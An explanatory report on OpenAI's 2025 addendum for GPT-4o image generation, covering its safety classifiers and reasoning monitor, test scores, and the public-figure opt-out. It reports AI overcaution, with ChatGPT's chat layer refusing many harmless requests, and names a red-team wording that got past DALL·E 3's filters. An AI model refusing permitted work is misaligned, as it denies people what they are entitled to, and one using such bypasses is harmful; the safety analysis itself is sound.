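# OpenAI's March 2025 Addendum on GPT-4o Image Generation

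## What OpenAI released and announced on 25 March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator, called 4o image generation, to ChatGPT. Until then, ChatGPT had sent image requests to DALL·E 3, a separate model. OpenAI built the new generator into GPT-4o, the model that was already writing ChatGPT's answers. It could edit photographs that users uploaded, make images that passed for photographs, and put readable text in images, all of which DALL·E 3 did poorly or not at all.

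OpenAI loosened its content rules with the release. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but it now allowed images of adult public figures. It was also more permissive about violent and hateful imagery, including hateful symbols in some contexts. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a 13-page document published the same day, gives the company's account of the risks and safeguards.

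### System cards and addenda

A system card is a developer's public report on an AI system it releases. It describes what the system can do, how people tested it, what went wrong in the tests and which safeguards the developer added. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, is fairly typical. It covers the training data, the work of more than 100 outside red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a system break its rules), measurements of particular risks such as voice cloning, and tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for risks of severe harm. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, contributed assessments.

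That card is mostly about voice, because OpenAI was preparing to ship a voice mode. Red teaming ran in four phases, and the third, with 65 testers, was the only one in which people worked with a version of the model that could output images.

A system card also describes a model at a single point in time. In May 2025, when OpenAI set up a separate web page for ongoing safety results, it said that system cards share "safety metrics at launch", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. If a released model later gains a feature, OpenAI often writes an addendum, a shorter report that relies on the existing card. The company uses the form loosely. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* links to an addendum on Codex, a coding product, while OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a change in how ChatGPT responds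 to people in distress rather than a new feature.

OpenAI aimed to describe "the marginal risks" in the image addendum, meaning those that image generation adds to what the GPT-4o card already covered. A reader therefore needs both documents, and has to check whether a topic missing from the addendum appears in the card, which is mainly about speech. OpenAI still publishes addenda for its GPT-6 models, but no longer for its image generator. Its list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, has a full system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, a later version of the generator.

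### From announcement to retirement

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* introduced the model on 13 May 2024. GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni") accepts text, audio, images and video, and can produce text, audio and images. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new multimodal GPT-4 Omni combines text, vision and audio*, OpenAI initially released only text and image input with text output. Image output followed ten months later, and Willison pointed out in a launch-day blog post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, that Google's Gemini had offered it first.

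On 25 March 2025, the new generator became the default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, according to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Enterprise and education customers were to get access soon, and developers within weeks. OpenAI also added the generator to Sora, its video tool. People who preferred DALL·E could still use it through a dedicated version of ChatGPT.

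The switch was gradual. Willison reported that some users were still getting DALL·E pictures, and that the interface didn't show this until a note appeared on the older model's images. A few early anecdotes about what the new generator would or would not draw are therefore probably about the old one.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after giving notice (OpenAI, 2026). Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Image generation remained available. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it uses "a similar base model" but is a different model from the retired text GPT-4o. This seems to conflict slightly with the addendum, where OpenAI described the generator as embedded "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. Both descriptions may be true if the two models share a base and OpenAI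 trained them separately afterwards. By February 2026 ChatGPT was also running a newer version of the generator, so the help page doesn't establish what was running in March 2025.

### How the generator works, and what it made possible

DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. It starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, across the whole image at once, until a picture is left. It learns to do this from a huge number of training images, as heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains.

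OpenAI describes 4o image generation as autoregressive, which is how language models write. The model produces a sequence one piece at a time and chooses each piece in the light of all the earlier ones. If the pieces of an image are x₁ to xₙ, the model treats the probability of the whole image as a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model generates an image by picking the first piece, x₁, then x₂ given x₁, and so on. Robison's *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT* describes the picture as appearing from left to right and top to bottom, like writing on a page. The user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any uploaded pictures can all be context for the first piece, so a user can refine an image by talking about it.

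Gabriel Goh, who led the research, speculated to Robison that this difference might explain why the new generator is better at producing legible text and at "binding", which means keeping each property attached to the right object. A generator with poor binding may draw a red star and no triangle when asked for a blue star and a red triangle. Goh said most generators can handle around 5 to 8 objects and the new one 15 to 20, while the launch post gives a range of 10 to 20 for the new one.

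GPT-4o's image generation may differ less from diffusion than the addendum suggests. One sample image in OpenAI's launch post shows a woman writing on a whiteboard. The text OpenAI had the model put on the board includes a small diagram in which tokens go into a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), then into a diffusion stage, and come out as pixels. Taken literally, the diagram describes a hybrid in which the autoregressive part produces a compressed plan of the image and a diffusion part renders it. A demonstration image is weak evidence for an architecture, but OpenAI probably didn't include the diagram by accident.

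In the addendum OpenAI argued that the new design brings three abilities, and that these bring new risks:

- **Transforming images.** The generator takes one or more pictures as input and produces a changed or related one. Willison uploaded a photograph of himself and asked for a selfie with a bear. The result garbled the writing on his T-shirt and gave him an extra earphone, but it was recognisably him. The same ability lets a user alter a picture of somebody else.
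- **Photorealism.** Some outputs look like photographs. OpenAI's own samples include a paparazzi-style shot of Karl Marx hurrying through the car park of the Mall of America with luxury shopping bags.
- **Following detailed instructions.** The generator can render text and instructional diagrams. OpenAI showed this off with a street sign about broom parking for witches, and named schematics for making weapons as the corresponding danger.

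OpenAI calls the risks "net-new", which is an overstatement for the industry as a whole. When Robison asked the company about safeguards, she could already cite nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift from a Microsoft model and pictures of Kamala Harris with a gun from xAI's Grok. But the change was real for ChatGPT's users, who could now combine all three abilities in one conversation, at no charge. They could upload a photograph of a real person, describe a scene in detail, and get back an image that looks like a record of an event.

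### One request through the safety stack

If a user asks for a realistic picture of a colleague lying badly beaten in a car park, OpenAI applies several layers of checks, which it calls the safety stack, before the user sees any image.

The message goes first to the chat model, which determines whether to start the image generator. OpenAI has trained the chat model to refuse requests that break the company's policies, so it may respond with a text refusal instead of starting the generator. OpenAI relies on this safeguard, called the chat model refusal, both in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which outside developers use its models.

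A user might get the chat model to accept a request by claiming, for example, that the picture is for a film's make-up department. When the chat model then calls the image generator, prompt blocking applies. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort material into categories, examine the text and any images in the prompt. If they flag it, the generator stops before making a picture. This second check is useful because the classifiers may still flag a prompt that the chat model accepted.

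If the request passes here too, the generator makes the image, but a final layer, output blocking, checks it before the user sees it. Classifiers look for child sexual abuse material, and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" checks the image against OpenAI's content policies. The monitor is a model that processes both images and text, and OpenAI trained it specifically to reason about those policies. Because output blocking examines the finished image, while the earlier layers have only the prompt, it can also catch violations that result from harmless-looking requests.

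According to the launch post, OpenAI trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written safety rules and used it during development to find ambiguities in them. The wording of a policy therefore matters a good deal in practice. A flat ban on public figures is easy to apply, but a rule that permits a hateful symbol in a "neutral" context depends on how the monitor interprets "neutral".

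OpenAI calls prompt blocking and output blocking "system mitigations". It tested them with and without the chat model's refusals, because stricter filtering also rejects requests that the rules allow.

All of these layers also apply to users OpenAI believes are under 18, with extra limits on some kinds of content. Children under 13 may not use its products. OpenAI did not explain in the addendum how it decides that a user is probably a minor.

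Later versions of the generator kept the basic design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the card for a 2026 version, describes upstream refusals, classifiers on the input and a final check of the image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* also lists a joint analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt, aimed at malicious edits. This should help in cases like the beaten colleague, where the photograph is harmless and only the instruction is a problem.

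### Three places to read the new rules

The launch post left out most of the rule changes. Its short safety section lists what OpenAI was still blocking, such as sexual deepfakes, and mentions "heightened restrictions" on images of real people. It does not mention hateful symbols or the new permission to depict public figures. One sentence refers to evaluations of further risk areas "below", but none follow. OpenAI presumably copied that sentence from the addendum, where tables of results do follow it.

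In the addendum's rules, OpenAI wrote that it was "not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures", who could opt out, and that users could generate hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts as long as they didn't clearly endorse extremism. Willison remarked that the most interesting details were, as usual, "tucked away" in the system card update, and he singled out the policy on public figures.

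In both the addendum and the launch post, OpenAI promised to attach C2PA metadata to images, which is signed data in the file that records the image's origin. The addendum otherwise mentions only "internal tooling" to help assess whether an image came from OpenAI's products. The launch post is more specific, describing an internal search tool that uses "technical attributes of generations". Jackie Shannon, a product lead at OpenAI, likewise told Robison that the company would be able to "look up images".

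The third document is Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), an essay from the same week. Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote that outsiders could easily miss the significance of the change, which she summed up as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. Most of the essay gives reasons for rules already in the addendum, but one change appears only here. ChatGPT would no longer refuse requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, or making their eyes look more Asian. Jang thought the earlier refusals implied that the features themselves were offensive. She also described the opt-out as open to anyone the models can depict, which is broader than the addendum's wording about public figures.

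| Subject | Addendum | Launch post | Jang's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Allowed, with an opt-out | No mention of the new rule | Reasons, and an opt-out for anyone |
| Hateful symbols | Allowed in some contexts | No mention | Reasons |
| Requests once refused as "offensive" | No mention | No mention | Change announced, with examples |
| Tracing images | "Internal tooling" | Internal search tool | No mention |
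| Styles of living artists | Refused | No mention | No mention |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the release "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom" in a launch-day post on X, which BGR reprinted in *Sam Altman's tone-deaf response to ChatGPT stealing content and creating deepfakes* (2025). He wrote that OpenAI aimed for a tool that doesn't create offensive material "unless you want it to, in which case within reason it does". He added that the company would watch how it went and listen to society.

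Reporters were less enthusiastic. BGR accused OpenAI of deliberately not imposing stricter rules, and Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025) described the generator as having "fewer guardrails than its predecessors". Jang had expected people to think OpenAI had lowered its safety standards, which she considered unfair to her colleagues' work. The two sides are partly talking about different things. OpenAI did permit more than before, as Altman had advertised, but it also put several layers of checks behind the permissions and still refused requests for the style of a living artist. A narrower rule that is enforced well could be safer than a broad ban that often fails, but whether that describes this release depends on how well the checks worked.

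## How OpenAI tested the safeguards

Before launch, OpenAI tested the safety stack on three sets of prompts. It scored the results for both bad images that got through and good requests that the system refused.

### Three sets of prompts

One set of test conversations came from human testers. OpenAI's staff first tried out the generator to see what it could do and where testers should concentrate. OpenAI then recruited outside red teamers from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of testers it has vetted, and from Scale AI, a company that supplies human work for training and testing AI models. The red teamers received a list of priority topics and were free to use jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording or staging meant to make a model ignore its rules. OpenAI later turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, which it ran against the safety stack.

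Replaying recorded conversations takes little effort and can be repeated, but it is an easier test than the original because the recorded prompts stay the same after a refusal, whereas a person would try something else. OpenAI also did not report how many people took part (though it had for GPT-4o itself), how long they had, or whether its engineers had already used the same conversations to tune the filters. If they had, the scores would make the system look somewhat better than it is.

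For the second set, OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its own written policies, some with uploaded images. This lets it test every part of the policy, including parts that human testers never reach. But the conversations come from the same rules that OpenAI trained its output monitor to apply, so they are unlikely to include dangers that the policy's writers didn't think of.

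The last set consisted of prompts reflecting "real-world scenarios". OpenAI took examples from across its safety categories and wanted them to match what users ask for. Nobody outside the company had used the new generator at scale yet, so the prompts presumably came from, or imitated, the traffic of its older image tools. Because the prompts were text only, this test didn't cover uploaded photographs of real people, which is where the new generator differed most from DALL·E 3.

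### The two scores

OpenAI calls the scores not_unsafe and not_overrefuse. According to the GPT-4.5 system card, which OpenAI (2025) published a month before the addendum, not_unsafe checks that the model did not produce output that is unsafe "according to OpenAI policy", and not_overrefuse checks that it "complied with a benign request". An automated grader makes both judgements. The addendum's own definitions are confusing because OpenAI phrased each one as a question to which "yes" is the bad answer, although a high score is good.

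A perfect system would score 1 on each. A system could get a perfect not_unsafe score just by refusing every request, or a perfect not_overrefuse score by refusing none. In August 2024, OpenAI reported the same two scores from its tests of GPT-4o's text and spoken answers. Text answers got 0.95 for not_unsafe and 0.81 for not_overrefuse, and spoken answers got 0.93 and 0.82.

OpenAI scored the image generator on each set twice, first with the system mitigations alone ("filters" in the table below) and then with the chat model's refusals added, as in ChatGPT. The last two columns show the scores as error rates.

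| Test set | Checks in use | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse | Unsafe | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside red teamers | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 | 2.5% | 17.0% |
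| Realistic prompts | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Realistic prompts | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 | 6.8% | 0.7% |

OpenAI comments on these numbers only to say that the synthetic conversations gave results similar to the human ones, which it took as "additional confidence" that its policies were working consistently. The claim of similarity is fair for unsafe images but less so for wrongful refusals, where the filters alone refused 10.1% of acceptable synthetic requests and 5.9% of acceptable human ones.

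The realistic prompts had the highest unsafe rate of the three sets, 6.8% with every check running, although nobody had designed them as attacks. OpenAI didn't discuss this. Perhaps attackers use suspicious words that give them away, while an ordinary-sounding prompt can still lead to a forbidden image. OpenAI may also have counted differently in this set. The figure almost certainly doesn't mean that 6.8% of everything ChatGPT drew broke the rules, because the prompts came from sensitive categories.

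### Whether the chat refusals were worth having

On the red teamers' conversations, adding the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If the first pair of percentages applies to requests that break the rules and the second to requests that don't, then for every 1,000 requests of each kind, the chat refusals would stop 16 more unsafe images and turn away 85 more legitimate requests. That is about five legitimate requests for each unsafe image. On the synthetic conversations, the same calculation gives 6 unsafe images and 69 legitimate requests, or more than eleven for each image.

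Refusing so many people's harmless requests for a gain of a point or two seems unjustified. The filters catch most of the bad images anyway, and few of the images at stake could do harm on a large scale. The refusals might be justified if the chat model were stopping the very worst images, which the filters should never miss. But we can't tell from the overall scores, which count a slightly too bloody film poster and a sexual deepfake as one failure each.

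The chat refusals did remove over a third of the bad images that would otherwise have got through, cutting the rate from 4.5% to 2.9%. If more than about 84% of the requests in a set break the rules, the chat refusals block more bad images than good requests. A collection of red-team conversations may well reach that share, but ordinary use falls far below it. On the realistic prompts, which are closest to normal use, the chat refusals made very little difference, raising wrongful refusals by only 0.3 points and cutting unsafe results by the same amount.

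Some of the refusals of harmless requests may have come from GPT-4o itself, which was already known to be over-cautious about pictures when OpenAI put it in front of the image generator. The GPT-4.5 card gave GPT-4o a not_overrefuse score of just 0.48 on a test of requests combining text and images, which means that it refused about half of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.96 on the same test, and its not_unsafe score was only slightly lower than GPT-4o's (0.96 against 0.99), so a chat layer need not refuse this many harmless requests.

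An outside benchmark suggests that ChatGPT had the same problem with its old image generator, DALL·E 3. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as one for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in Minecraft. They tested DALL·E 3 through the API and inside ChatGPT. In two privacy categories, the API refused 7.5% and 22% of the harmless prompts, while ChatGPT refused 88% and 91%. The image model was the same, so most of the difference must come from what ChatGPT added around it.

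Cheng and colleagues also tested generators from Google, Black Forest Labs and Stability AI. Across models and subjects, the systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). They did not test 4o image generation. Their results make it more likely that the pattern in OpenAI's tables is common, though o1's scores are an exception.

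### Percentages of what?

The calculation with a thousand of each is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not say what its overall scores are percentages of. An unsafe rate of 4.5% could be the share of all test conversations that ended in a forbidden image, or the share of forbidden images, or of forbidden requests, that the checks failed to stop.

The choice of denominator changes the score. Suppose that 1,000 prompts lead the generator to make 100 forbidden images, and the checks catch 95 of them. The five missed images give a not_unsafe score of 0.995 if they are divided by all 1,000 prompts, but 0.95 if they are divided by the 100 forbidden images. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator released six months later, uses the stricter count, defining not_unsafe as recall, the share of unsafe content that the checks block. The GPT-4.5 definition reads more like the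 lenient count. The addendum was published between the two and could follow either.

The addendum gives example counts for three risk areas, but one count is hard to reconcile with the reported score. Under instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI listed 25 examples from human red teaming and a not_unsafe score of 0.999. If the grader judged each of the 25 examples once, the nearest possible scores would be 0.96 and 1. OpenAI probably ran each example many times or averaged something other than passes and failures.

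OpenAI published neither the sizes of the sets nor error margins, so readers also can't tell which differences are real. If there were 1,000 realistic prompts, the change from 7.1% to 6.8% would be a difference of three images.

### The scores depend on the rules

The main limit of these scores is that they measure compliance with whatever policy is in force, which better bookkeeping would not change. OpenAI has been open about this, describing not_unsafe in its later addendum on distressed users as a check for output "disallowed under the relevant OpenAI policy". If OpenAI loosens the policy, some images stop being violations and the score rises, even if the generator produces the same images as before.

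In an invented example, a company tests its image generator with 1,000 requests. Of these, 100 ask for a politician doing something ordinary, like buying bread, and the system draws 40 and refuses 60. The other 900 requests, on other subjects, result in 20 images that nobody would want to allow. They also include 500 perfectly acceptable requests, of which the system wrongly refuses 25.

The company's old rule forbids pictures of politicians, and its new rule allows them. In the table, not_unsafe is a share of all 1,000 requests, and not_overrefuse is a share of the acceptable requests. The last column shows the results if the company also adjusts its filters to allow all 100 requests for pictures of politicians.

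| | Old rule | New rule, same images | New rule, looser filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians drawn | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Images that break the rule | 60 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| not_unsafe | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 25 of 500 | 85 of 600 | 25 of 600 |
| not_overrefuse | 0.950 | 0.858 | 0.958 |

The images are the same in the first two columns, but the unsafe rate falls by two thirds because 40 pictures of politicians no longer count as violations. Wrongful refusals rise because refusing the other 60 requests was correct under the old rule and is now a mistake. After the company loosens its filters to match the new rule, the system produces those 60 pictures too, and both scores are better than they were under the old rule.

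The scores are useful for checking whether OpenAI enforces its rules, but they would be the same if the newly permitted images were causing harm. The result may still be good, since pictures of politicians buying bread are harmless and a rule against them was probably too broad. Judging whether the rules are right would require an assessment of the images that doesn't start from OpenAI's policy, or evidence of what people do with them.

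Outsiders who try to make such a judgement face the same difficulty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal definition of a harmful prompt, and they built their method so that others can generate test prompts for a different policy. Some of ChatGPT's refusals in their privacy categories may have been correct under OpenAI's rules at the time, which were strict about real people, even though the researchers counted the prompts as benign.

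In the addendum, OpenAI compared the new generator with DALL·E 3 only on demographic bias and gave no DALL·E 3 figures for either safety score. A safety comparison would have helped. OpenAI could have given both generators the same prompts and graded all of the images under both the old and new rules. The grades under the old rules would have shown how much more previously forbidden material was now coming out, while those under the new rules would have shown whether the new safeguards were better at stopping what was still forbidden.

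### Tests of later versions

OpenAI changed its method for the later generators. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April 2026, gives counts in place of the old named scores. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 images from them. A grading model judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke the rules. By this measure, 685 images (22.0%) broke them. The checks would have caught 658 of those and missed 27.

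Those 27 images are 0.9% of all the images and 3.9% of the forbidden ones. The addendum's corresponding figure for red-team conversations was 2.9%, but comparing these figures can't show whether Images 2.0 is safer than its predecessor. The prompts were different, and OpenAI had moved from checking images against its list of forbidden categories to what it calls a "more outcome-based evaluation" of harm. The comparison also depends on which count OpenAI used in 2025. Images 2.0's failure rate is about a third of its predecessor's if OpenAI counted all images, and somewhat higher if it counted only forbidden ones.

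The choice of denominator also matters within the Images 2.0 results. OpenAI tested a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before it generates an image. This mode often turned a bad request into a harmless picture, so only 464 of 6,944 images (6.7%) broke the rules. The checks missed 58 of those 464. That miss rate of 12.5%, which measures how well the filters work, is more than three times the standard mode's. But the share of all images that broke the rules and got through, which measures how often an attack succeeds, is almost the same in both modes, at 0.8% for thinking and 0.9% for standard.

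OpenAI also counted how many of the 685 forbidden images each layer would have caught. The check on the finished image caught 598. The check on the prompt caught 529, but the image check also caught all but 60 of these. The prompt check was therefore nearly 90% redundant, yet without it the number of forbidden images getting through would have risen from 27 to 87. This only indirectly supports the chat refusals OpenAI used in 2025, because the prompt check in Images 2.0 is a safety classifier and not the chat model's own judgement. OpenAI also didn't report how many good requests the prompt check turned away.

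For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) finally compared new models with an old one on the same prompts. Forbidden images reached the user on 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, the two new models, compared with 1.64% with Images 2.0.

To find out whether such differences could be luck, OpenAI used McNemar's test. The test ignores every prompt on which the two versions did equally well or equally badly. If the old version alone fails on b prompts and the new version alone fails on c, then two equally safe versions should split those prompts about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. For c smaller than b, the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is:

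p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, c)] / 2^(b+c)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the old version alone failed on 12 prompts and the new one alone on 6, the new one would seem twice as good, but p would be about 0.24, meaning luck would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four. OpenAI used the usual significance threshold of 0.05. No difference in forbidden images shown to users met it, overall or in any of nine policy categories. At an earlier step, however, both new models answered significantly more of the hostile prompts with a harmless picture, which left the filters with less to block.

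Some impressive percentages in the category results are also based on little data. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 39 prompts, so the improvement is probably one image. OpenAI noted that sample sizes varied, that the automated labels may contain errors, and that it had not corrected for making many comparisons at once.

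Images 2.0 also did worse in this test than in its own card, with 1.64% of prompts leading to a forbidden image on screen, compared with 0.9% earlier. OpenAI gave no reason. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed in the intervening five months. It is unwise to infer a trend from one card to the next when results for the same generator differ this much.

Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the new Images 2.6 versions of Sunburst and Flare on 3,077 difficult prompts in autumn 2026. The safeguards failed to block forbidden images on 1.72% and 2.14% of the prompts, respectively. OpenAI also compared the new models directly with their predecessors and found no significant overall difference, although the rates appear to show a clear decline when compared with those in the 2.5 card.

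These comparisons improve on the addendum, which had no baseline and no significance test. But OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no equivalent of the addendum's not_overrefuse metric, so readers can't tell from them whether ChatGPT still refuses as many harmless requests as it did in March 2025.

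## Public figures: from a block to an opt-out

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E's block on images of public figures with a policy that let GPT-4o depict any adult public figure who hadn't opted out.

### The DALL·E block

Filtering prompts for famous names is not enough to keep famous people out of images. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, an early version of the model occasionally drew public figures when the prompt didn't name them. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT refuse requests for public figures, extending a blocklist of particular people, and adding a classifier to find and remove public figures in finished images. On its public page for DALL·E 3, OpenAI mentioned only that the system would decline requests for "a public figure by name".

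When OpenAI tested these measures on 500 synthetic prompts, the number of images of public figures fell to zero, according to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. This is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the block always worked, since a system that failed on 0.6% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 500 (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Red teamers had also found wordings that could get around DALL·E 3's protections, such as asking for an image "in the style of a CCTV video".

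In a post on the 2024 elections, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US vote, or more than 8,000 a day. OpenAI reported the figure under the heading "Preventing deepfakes", but ChatGPT was blocking all such requests, so the total includes jokes and classroom illustrations as well as attempted forgeries. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of each there were. The figure is therefore evidence both against the block, because many people wanted these pictures, and for it, because some of them presumably wanted to deceive voters.

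### What OpenAI allowed instead

In the addendum, OpenAI called its new approach to public figures "more fine-grained". It applied the same safeguards as when a user uploads a realistic photo of a person for editing. The system should still refuse a sexual image of a president, for example, or one that breaks the rules on violence, hateful imagery or instructions for illicit activities. It should also refuse photorealistic images of public figures who are minors.

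OpenAI's list of categories does not name deception, though it ends with "other areas". The omission matters because a realistic picture of a minister accepting an envelope of cash contains no blood, nudity or hateful symbols. Whether it is satire or a forgery depends mostly on a caption added later, which the safety stack never sees. A filter that refused every realistic picture of a politician doing something discreditable would also refuse a good deal of satire.

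OpenAI dealt with deception partly through rules for users. Its guidance page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated on 22 July, bars people from making images to impersonate, harass or defraud others, and from misleading people by hiding the use of AI.

The same guidance forbids editing an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user may type a request for a picture of the prime minister in a clown's hat, but needs the prime minister's consent to upload a photograph of them and ask ChatGPT to add the hat. The filters described in the addendum may well treat the two requests alike, as OpenAI said they would.

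### Who can opt out, and how

The addendum offers the opt-out to public figures, while Joanne Jang's *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* offers it to "anyone who can be depicted by our models".

The difference is larger than it looks because the generator can work from an uploaded photograph as well as a text prompt. From text alone, it can probably produce a good likeness only of people whose pictures were common in its training data, most of whom are famous. With a photograph, it can in principle depict anyone. If Jang meant her wording literally, a schoolteacher could opt out to stop pupils from putting her in embarrassing pictures. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

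OpenAI's later guidance is consistent with the addendum. In July 2025, OpenAI invited public figures to "let us know through this form" if they didn't want the generator to depict them. It offered no similar opt-out to private people, who had the consent rule for edits and could report abuse afterwards.

Jang had argued that anyone should be able to opt out, because OpenAI should not decide who is "important enough". A form for public figures brings that decision back. If a town councillor or someone whose video went viral last week fills it in, OpenAI must either decide whether that person is a public figure or accept everyone who applies, which amounts to Jang's policy.

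OpenAI has not explained, in the addendum or in the guidance, what happens after someone submits the form, including whether it asks for proof of identity, how long it takes to act, how it enforces the block, and whether the block covers edits of uploaded photographs. Blocking a name would not catch every case, because a user can ask for "the current president of France" instead, and DALL·E 3 could draw famous people whom nobody had named. To catch those cases, OpenAI would need to recognise the face in the finished image, which would require a reference picture of each person on the list.

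There also seem to be no published numbers on how many people have opted out, or on how often the generator draws them anyway. OpenAI does publish counts for other kinds of requests. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 requests from users worldwide for access to their data in 2024, of which the company denied 534, and 751,976 requests for deletion. A similar count for the image opt-out would show whether anyone uses it.

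The available accounts are only impressions. On launch day, Willison wondered whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" to opt out. Two weeks later, a short commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted a flood of images of public figures and remarked that "our politicians" seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. The second explanation is easy to believe, since the launch post hadn't mentioned the opt-out. In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Images in ChatGPT* explained how to report an image that may break the rules but did not mention an opt-out.

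### The arguments over the opt-out

OpenAI argues for allowing pictures of public figures because they have educational, historical, satirical and political uses. This seems right. Newspaper cartoonists draw presidents without asking permission, and it is strange to ban a general-purpose drawing tool from drawing a country's leaders. Jang added that developers tend to weigh small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases, and rarely count the good things people never make because a model refused. The 250,000 requests rejected in 2024 give some idea of how many such things there might be.

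The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points to two other possible reasons for the change: competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and political pressure in the United States on AI companies to be "less woke". These may help explain the timing of the change, but they don't affect the strength of Jang's argument.

The main objection is that an opt-out puts the burden on the person in the picture. BGR complained that OpenAI was letting ChatGPT create deepfakes "with such ease". To prevent this, people have to know that the list exists, find the form, and repeat the process for every other company that offers one. Until they opt out, images of them are allowed by default, and many will hear of the list only after somebody has circulated a fake. A head of government with a press office can opt out easily, but a first-time candidate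 for a local council is unlikely to have heard of the form.

An opt-out also fits badly with OpenAI's own reasons for the change, because it blocks every picture of a person, including the satirical and educational ones that OpenAI wanted to permit. A powerful politician who dislikes cartoons can block them by filling in a form, while the people who most need protection are the least likely to use it. If the aim is to allow satire and stop forgery, limits on what the picture shows achieve most of it, and the opt-out adds a restriction that doesn't distinguish between the two.

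OpenAI chose a different default for video later that year. In its Sora app, people could appear in other users' videos if they had first made a "cameo" of themselves, which is closer to an opt-in. When the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked about the difference, OpenAI pointed to its statement that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raises concerns about likeness, misuse and deception (*Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, 2025). A moving, talking fake is probably more persuasive than a still one, but OpenAI had also named photorealism as a new risk of 4o image generation, so the risks differ in degree.

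Dead public figures can't opt out themselves, and this soon became an issue with Sora. After users made what OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., the company and King's estate issued a joint statement (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures but held that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used". It allowed representatives and estates to ask that a likeness not appear in Sora cameos. Fortune noted that it wasn't clear how OpenAI would distinguish public figures from historical ones. For ChatGPT's images, the addendum mentions only public figures who wish to opt out themselves, so it is unclear whether an estate can opt out for someone who has died.

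### No score for public figures

The addendum gives separate safety scores for erotic content, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, and for instructions for illicit activities, but not for public figures. Some test prompts in those categories may have asked for politicians or actors, but the results don't show how the system did on them. In any case, an ordinary picture of a politician no longer counted as a failure under the new policy.

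The addendum therefore contains less evidence about public figures, the people most affected by the new rule, than OpenAI had given for the old one. The DALL·E 3 test was simple, but it specifically measured whether images of public figures got through. OpenAI could have run an equally simple test of the opt-out by putting a few dozen willing celebrities on the list before launch and having red teamers try to get pictures of them by name, by description and from photographs. It could also have shown people a sample of the newly permitted images and measured how many they took for real news photographs. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring how people used the new permission, but monitoring starts after the images are in circulation.

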